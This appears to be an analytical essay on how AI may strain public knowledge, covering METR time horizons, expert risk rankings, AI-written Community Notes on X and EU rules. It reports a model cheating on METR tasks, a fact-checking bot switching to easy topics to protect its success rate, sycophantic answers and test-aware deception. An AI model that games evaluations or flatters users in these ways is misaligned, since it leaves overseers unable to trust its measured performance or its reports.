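The best-known measure of AI's growing capability is the "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software. According to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. It then took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

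On this measure, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every seven months.

Growth has been faster since 2024. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 89 days, though a correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated it at about four months. Over a two-year response, horizons would grow 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time, 64-fold with a four-month one, and nearly 300-fold with an 89-day one.

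METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot.

In June METR ran into a different problem when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. An assessor's estimate therefore depends heavily on how they count cheating.

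*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The team had predicted that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because, as with the earlier test, the model does so well on the tasks that they can't measure its limit precisely.

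### Why a longer time horizon does not measure harm

A 64-fold longer time horizon doesn't mean 64 times as many forgeries or overlooked errors. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can score, while harm depends on what people do with a model and how institutions react. Some harms don't require long tasks. Once software can clone a voice convincingly, a model that can also work alone for a week adds little to a fake phone call. Adoption also has a ceiling. If 20% of lawyers use chatbots, that share can rise at most fivefold.

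Figures for an institution's actual workload are more useful. The table projects several growth rates over two years, assuming each continues unchanged.

| What is growing | Observed growth | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, recent rate | Doubles every 4 months | 64-fold |
| METR's time horizon, 2019–2025 rate | Doubles every 7 months | 11-fold |
| Code changes at the company that He and colleagues studied | 3.1-fold in about 15 months | 6-fold |
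| Submissions to the conference ICML | More than doubled in a year | More than 4-fold |
| Articles submitted to Elsevier's journals | 20% in a year | 1.4-fold |

One year of growth is weak evidence for a projection, and AI caused only part of these increases. Even so, the workloads have grown far more slowly than the time horizon. A publisher that needs two years to respond could probably cope with 1.4 times as many articles, but a volunteer-run conference might not cope with four times as many papers.

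### The case for severe disruption

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They estimate this would take about 1,000 times today's research effort, or 10,000 times if slow experiments and scarce equipment limit progress. They project that AI research effort would grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

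That projection could be a million times too high and still meet their threshold. The assumption about experiments is more open to doubt. In their model, extra thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories, though with diminishing returns. But if a drug trial needs five years of follow-up, extra thinking can't shorten it to one.

People would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

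They expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive but see four dangers. AI might become so persuasive that people believe false claims. People might instead become so wary that they reject good arguments too. Ideologies might spread quickly because they are catchy, whether or not they are true. And people might ignore a discovery as important as the Earth orbiting the Sun. Only persuasion has been tested much, and the trials described earlier found large effects that mostly faded within months.

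Some readers of the paper think it understates the danger. They argue that fact-checking works only while people agree on what counts as evidence, and that rapid discoveries could destroy that agreement. They also doubt that AI forecasters could earn public trust soon enough, because a track record takes time to build. This second objection is strong, because if forecasts take a year to check and a company replaces its model every four months, the public can only see the record of a model three versions old.

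The prediction of a general collapse is weaker because it relies on imagined scenarios. Earlier major discoveries did not change most everyday standards of evidence. For example, people who learned that the Earth moves still trusted receipts and eyewitnesses.

### Conditions that reinforce themselves

Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, argues that both good and bad conditions for knowledge tend to reinforce themselves. People with reliable information and good tools can recognise better ones, and people without them may not notice what they lack. Cults, for example, often make members cut off friends who would question the group. AI adds more feedback loops, since models train partly on what earlier models wrote, and early chatbots shape what users expect and will pay for.

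Forethought accepts that some forces slow the growth of these risks. Keeping up a deception takes effort and willing helpers, and people who have been fooled find new ways to check claims. But AI can do the work without human helpers, and people adapt only at human speed.

A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the rates of growth and correction. Suppose a distortion would grow by 10% a month if nobody corrected it, and institutions can remove 15% of it each month. Once they start, it shrinks by about 6.5% a month. If they start a year late, it will have tripled, and they will need about 17 months to bring it back to its original size. If it would grow by 20% a month without correction, the same effort only slows its growth to 2% a month.

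Nobody has measured these rates for any real distortion. The two loops that Forethought attributes to AI differ in strength. Developers can weaken the training loop by keeping older data. The market loop has better support, because people in experiments rated flattering answers more highly.

Forethought suspects that epistemic conditions may become extreme more easily when they are getting worse than when they are improving. For example, employees could drift into closed information bubbles before their employers or regulators reacted. By contrast, if readers began checking where claims came from, politicians would switch to subtler language, but readers would still be better off. Forethought says it has not explored this asymmetry deeply.

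In *Project ideas* (January 2024), Finnveden warned that bad epistemic conditions might not correct themselves, because people might lose the judgement they need to switch to better sources. He was also unsure whether AI would learn to analyse such problems before or after causing them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, is pessimistic about that order. In a comment on Forethought's piece, he argues that AI is speeding up fields with quick, easy feedback, such as mathematics and programming, while philosophy and long-term strategy lag behind. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can check the answers, which it can't do for questions such as whether a foreign policy is wise. He counts manipulation among the fast fields, since people's reactions also provide quick feedback. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research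 may be an intermediate training checkpoint* reports his view that models are even worse at philosophy than people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect uneven progress, with the fastest in fields where reasoning or simulation can replace experiments. Philosophy could be one of those fields because it needs no laboratory, but Dai places it among the slow ones. The evidence so far favours Dai, because AI systems have produced proofs that a computer can check, while experts rejected AI agents' results on open research questions. However, that evidence covers few cases and concerns today's training methods.

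### The case for slower change

Organisations often take years to use what a technology already offers. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this limits how fast AI can change society. Electricity is the standard example. The economic historian Paul David estimated that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Motors took roughly another 20 years to supply half, partly because owners had to redesign their factories.

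Chatbots have spread much faster among individuals, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release. People can ask a chatbot for a cover letter, or stop posting on a forum, without making a change as large as redesigning a factory.

Slow adoption of AI by organisations can increase the risks. An author can start writing with AI in an afternoon, while a journal may need a year to choose, test and approve an AI system for checking manuscripts. The number of claims can therefore grow faster than the journal's ability to check them.

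Past shocks give better grounds for reassurance. Courts found other ways to judge witnesses after they gave up trial by ordeal, and photographs remained useful evidence despite retouching. Email is still useful, even though the security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of it as spam in 2024. Filters keep most spam away from readers, and because software does the filtering, it can keep up as spam increases.

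These examples make adaptation look somewhat easier than it was, since people remember the institutions that survived. Spam is also easier to handle than most of the problems in earlier sections, because users quickly report a filter's mistakes, whereas a journal may need years to learn that it accepted a faulty paper.

### How 272 experts rank the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

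For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. In the scenario where governments and companies took no extra precautions, false or misleading information ranked fifth, with an average severity of 3.44. The three highest risks all scored 3.49, so rank is a poor guide to which of the top risks is most severe.

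The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. The average severities are almost equal, so the experts apparently expect false information to do serious damage but to cause catastrophe less often.

The experts ranked the risks differently when asked for their three greatest concerns than when asked to rate severity. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common concern, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, while 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose the loss of a shared reality. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but 20th by severity. Experts rated severity only in fields they knew, while everyone could name any risk as a concern. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale may have missed something that worried people.

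The study took its risk definitions from Slattery and colleagues' repository, according to its summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The ranking therefore does not show how harms outside those definitions, such as overloaded reviewers, compare with the risks it includes.

The probabilities also warrant caution because many of the experts specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasts. The experts estimated how bad each harm could become by 2030, not how fast it would grow. Repeating the study every year would show whether experts were becoming more worried, but it would not measure how fast the harms were growing.

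### How one mechanism could feed another

The risks could also grow faster than any single trend suggests if the mechanisms strengthen one another, which Yang and colleagues think is likely. The evidence for the possible links between them varies widely.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More AI-written work leads reviewers to check less of it | Partial: human comments became rarer at one software company, but AI reviews spread at the same time |
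| Working with AI leaves people less able to find errors | Partial: one small trial with programmers found this immediately after the task |
| Private answers reduce public contributions | Good for the first months after ChatGPT's release |
| Fewer public contributions make later models worse | None so far in programming, where models have kept improving |
| AI reviewers overlook errors that resemble their own | Partial: AI judges favour similar models, but nobody has counted the errors that get through |
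| People who rely on AI become easier to persuade | Untested |
| Convincing fakes make people stop trying to find out what is true | Argued, not measured |
| Chatbots repeat people's beliefs until the beliefs harden | Simulations, and weak evidence from real conversations |

A reader commenting on Forethought's piece suggests that fakes could do harm even if they convince no one. People may correctly conclude that they can't tell what is real, give up trying, and fall back on whatever their own side believes.

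When risks are linked, modest increases in each multiply into a larger increase in harm. Suppose the number of faulty code changes doubles and the share that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 30%. Three times as many faults then get through, more than either change would cause alone.

A company could test whether a heavy workload and reliance on AI make each other worse. It would randomly assign reviewers to a short or long queue, with or without an AI assistant, and plant 100 known faults in each group's work. Suppose reviewers with a short queue and no AI missed 20 faults, a long queue alone raised that to 30, and AI alone raised it to 25. If the two effects added up, reviewers with both would miss about 35. If they missed 50, the combination would have caused about 15 extra misses.

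## Choosing responses and checking that they work

When mechanisms are linked, one response can affect several at once. Software that writes corrections for false posts lets a platform check more claims, and the corrections may also make forgeries and one-sided arguments less effective. But volunteers might stop writing corrections themselves, or one model's mistakes might appear under thousands of posts.

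### Four questions to answer in advance

An assessor can put the same four questions to any proposed response:

1. Which mechanism should it act on?
2. Which quantity should change if it works?
3. What is that quantity now, or what would it be without the response?
4. What result would count as failure?

The assessor should answer all four questions before seeing any results, because almost every programme improves some measure. Suppose a course on deepfakes raises the share of fakes that students flag from 50% to 70%, but also raises the share of genuine videos they flag from 10% to 40%. The likelihood ratio of a student's "fake" verdict then falls from 5 to 1.75, so the verdict is weaker evidence that a video is fake. An organiser who counted only the fakes flagged would still call the course a success.

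### A worked example: AI-written notes on X

On X, volunteers can propose a short note that corrects a post or adds context, and other volunteers rate it. An algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose these "Community Notes", but people still decide which ones appear.

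X set pass marks in advance for AI writers of Community Notes, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at SpaceXAI. At least 95% of a new writer's last 50 notes must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A model also predicts whether raters will find the notes helpful. After that, X scores the writer by subtracting its unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and dividing by the total. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

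These pass marks measure approval rather than accuracy. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. When raters found fault with a note, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%), but they called AI notes unnecessary more often (37% against 26%). This was often because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

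Raters can miss an error that fits their beliefs, so fact-checkers should grade a random sample without knowing who wrote each note. If the limit is serious errors in 5% of notes, finding them in 11 or fewer of 400 sampled notes would be good evidence that the AI meets it.

AI can speed up the writing of Community Notes but not their rating. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd (2025)* found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that AI and human notes both took a median of about six hours to get a verdict. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's AI system, the Community Writer, was first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with another writer.

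### Agreement depends on the comparison

Li and Bakker scored each rating 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. An average across all raters would not show this difference.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. R Street Institute found that X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes across the whole platform. In Li and Bakker's sample, X published 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human notes, but the human notes had usually come earlier and had received nearly twice as many ratings. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. Someone who picked the baseline after seeing the results could report that AI writers were twice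 as successful as people or about a quarter less successful.

Cross-party agreement is hardest to get on political claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of 189 posts repeating false claims about the November elections. NewsGuard chose claims already in its database, so the figure does not describe all false posts.

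*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an election researcher's first-hand account, describes how pass marks can make this worse. More than 100 proposed notes addressed a false claim that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, but only about 2% had reached helpful status when the researcher checked. To keep up its success rate, the bot began writing about easier subjects, such as the causes of body odour. X could reduce this incentive by comparing each writer with others on the same topic.

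### What a published note does to sharing

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023. For each post with a published note, they combined similar posts that had no note to estimate what would have happened without it. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, because about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. If a third of the reposts were still to come when a note appeared, the same effect would cut the total by about 15%.

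The share of false posts that get a note matters even more. It was only 6.9% in NewsGuard's sample. At that rate, if each note cuts a post's reposts by 11.6% and all false posts are equally popular, total sharing of false posts falls by about 0.8%.

With these baselines, an assessor could set pass marks such as the following. The limits are illustrative.

| Measure | Baseline | Result that counts as failure |
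|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Human notes on the same posts | More than 11 of 400 AI notes contain a serious error |
| Time from post to published note | Median of 15.3 hours | The median stays above 10 hours |
| Agreement | Ratings of human notes on the same posts | Left-leaning or right-leaning raters score AI notes lower |
| Sharing | 11.6% fewer reposts over a post's life | The reduction stays below 15% |
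| Coverage | Notes on 6.9% of false election posts | Coverage stays below 20% |

The sharing figure comes from human-written notes, so AI notes need to be tested separately. X could withhold a random tenth of posts from AI writers and compare how much those posts and the rest are shared. This would also show whether AI replaces human writers. Miller and colleagues report that no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a published note. They treat this as added coverage, but people might have written some of those notes if AI had not done so first. R Street Institute reports that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable while AI notes multiplied, which is somewhat reassuring.

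### Too few raters

More writers help only if enough people rate their notes. R Street Institute calculated that X's volunteers supplied 304 ratings for every published AI note and 908 for every published human note. The Community Writer uses fewer ratings because it withdraws notes that seem likely to fail.

People can also improve an AI's draft instead of just voting on it. Since February 2026, X's Grok model has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of such notes. Feedback made them more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main claim. But X published collaborative notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

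### Trials of other tools

Accurate AI fact-checks do not necessarily make readers more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines, but showing people its verdicts did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while showing them fact-checks written by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure.

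Tools that trace claims to their sources need a similar check. In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the article, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong. Newer tools may do better, but a user should still open the link and see whether it supports the claim.

Forecasting assistants have produced better results. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people make predictions, some with help from an advanced language model and the rest with a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. The first group was 24% to 28% more accurate. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident helped. But the trial used only a few questions, and one of them strongly affected the results.

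AI has also helped small groups find common ground. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI mediator write statements for groups discussing divisive political issues. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the mediator did not check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false.

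Larger versions of this idea remain proposals. In a 2026 paper also titled *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland suggest using AI to summarise and moderate discussions among tens of thousands of people, whereas citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. They warn that AI summaries can leave out minority views. An organiser could test for this by adding a concern that 5% of participants share and counting how many summaries mention it.

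### When to trust an AI agent as a source

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, proposes conditions for relying on AI systems that find, judge and produce knowledge with little supervision. The paper does not test these conditions, and Google sells such systems.

| Condition | What an assessor can test now | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accuracy on questions with known answers, including answers that changed last week | Work that no human expert can judge |
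| Falsifiability, meaning that others can find out where a conclusion is wrong | Whether the cited sources support the claims | Whether the stated reasons really produced the answer |
| Honest conduct | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether answers change to please the user | Deliberate deception by a system that recognises tests |
| Provenance records | Whether signatures are valid and identify the agent and its owner | Tracking claims through many agents without exposing private data |
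| Knowledge sanctuaries | Whether named people have checked each entry | Who should choose the entries, and who should pay |

Honest conduct is one of the easiest responses to test. If an agent says it is 90% sure of each of 100 claims, about 10 should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, its stated confidence is misleading, even if it expresses doubt elsewhere.

To test falsifiability, the assessor can tell the agent that the study it called decisive has been retracted. If the agent's conclusion and confidence stay the same, the study was probably not decisive. This test reveals some false explanations, but an agent that passes may still have reached its answer in a way its explanation doesn't describe. According to the framework, explanations can also make people trust an answer too much, so the assessor should check whether users reject wrong answers more often when they see the reasons.

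Knowledge sanctuaries are protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. They would give humans and AI systems an independent source to compare answers with, which could help reveal errors that many models share. Sanctuaries alone would not keep people skilled, so the framework also recommends teaching critical inquiry, supporting librarians, editors and journalists, and designing agents that prompt users to think before they hand over a task.

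### What EU law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to elections and public debate, and reduce them. The duties extend to how a service is designed, so they can cover harm from true content. The duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

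The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is one. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, though generators already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026.

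Since February 2025, the Act has also banned manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Its definition concerns strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it does not easily cover unintended sycophancy.

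| Mechanism | Closest duty in these rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forged recordings | Marking and disclosure | Genuine recordings that people no longer believe |
| Persuasion | Ban on harmful manipulation, and risk assessment under the code | One-sided but true arguments, and ordinary flattery |
| Overloaded reviewers | None | Any limit on volume or support for reviewers |
| Loss of skill | From December 2027, attention to overreliance on high-risk systems | Regular practice without AI |
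| Fewer public contributions | None | Any incentive to share new solutions |
| Errors shared by many users | Systemic-risk duties, if the Commission designates the service | A public archive of past answers |

Not every gap calls for a new law. Journals can limit submissions themselves, and a hospital can schedule regular practice without AI.

### Abuse of power and unequal reach

A body that decides which claims are reliable can abuse that power. Official fact-checkers also depend on the government that appoints them, which can dismiss them and choose compliant replacements. In 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a website that rebutted false rumours about the election, and President Trump then fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs.

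Handing the job to a crowd does not fully remove the danger. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, SpaceXAI's Community Writer alone wrote 52%. Volunteers still decide which notes X publishes, but SpaceXAI can change which posts its writer skips. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that Meta is testing its own version in Latin America as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers, although Meta's Oversight Board does not consider such notes an adequate replacement.

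X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, which has let outside researchers study the system's weaknesses. A knowledge sanctuary should be equally open. To test it for bias, an auditor could submit 50 well-documented corrections that embarrass the government and 50 equally sound ones that embarrass its opponents. If the sanctuary accepted 25 of the first group and 45 of the second, it would have to explain the difference.

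Another objection is that tools mostly reach the people who need them least. Suppose 20% of readers install a source checker. Without it, these careful readers would believe 5% of the false claims they see, while everyone else would believe 30%, for an average of 25% across all readers. Even a perfect checker would lower that average only to 24%. A correction that every reader saw under the post would lower it to 20% by preventing just a fifth of the false beliefs.
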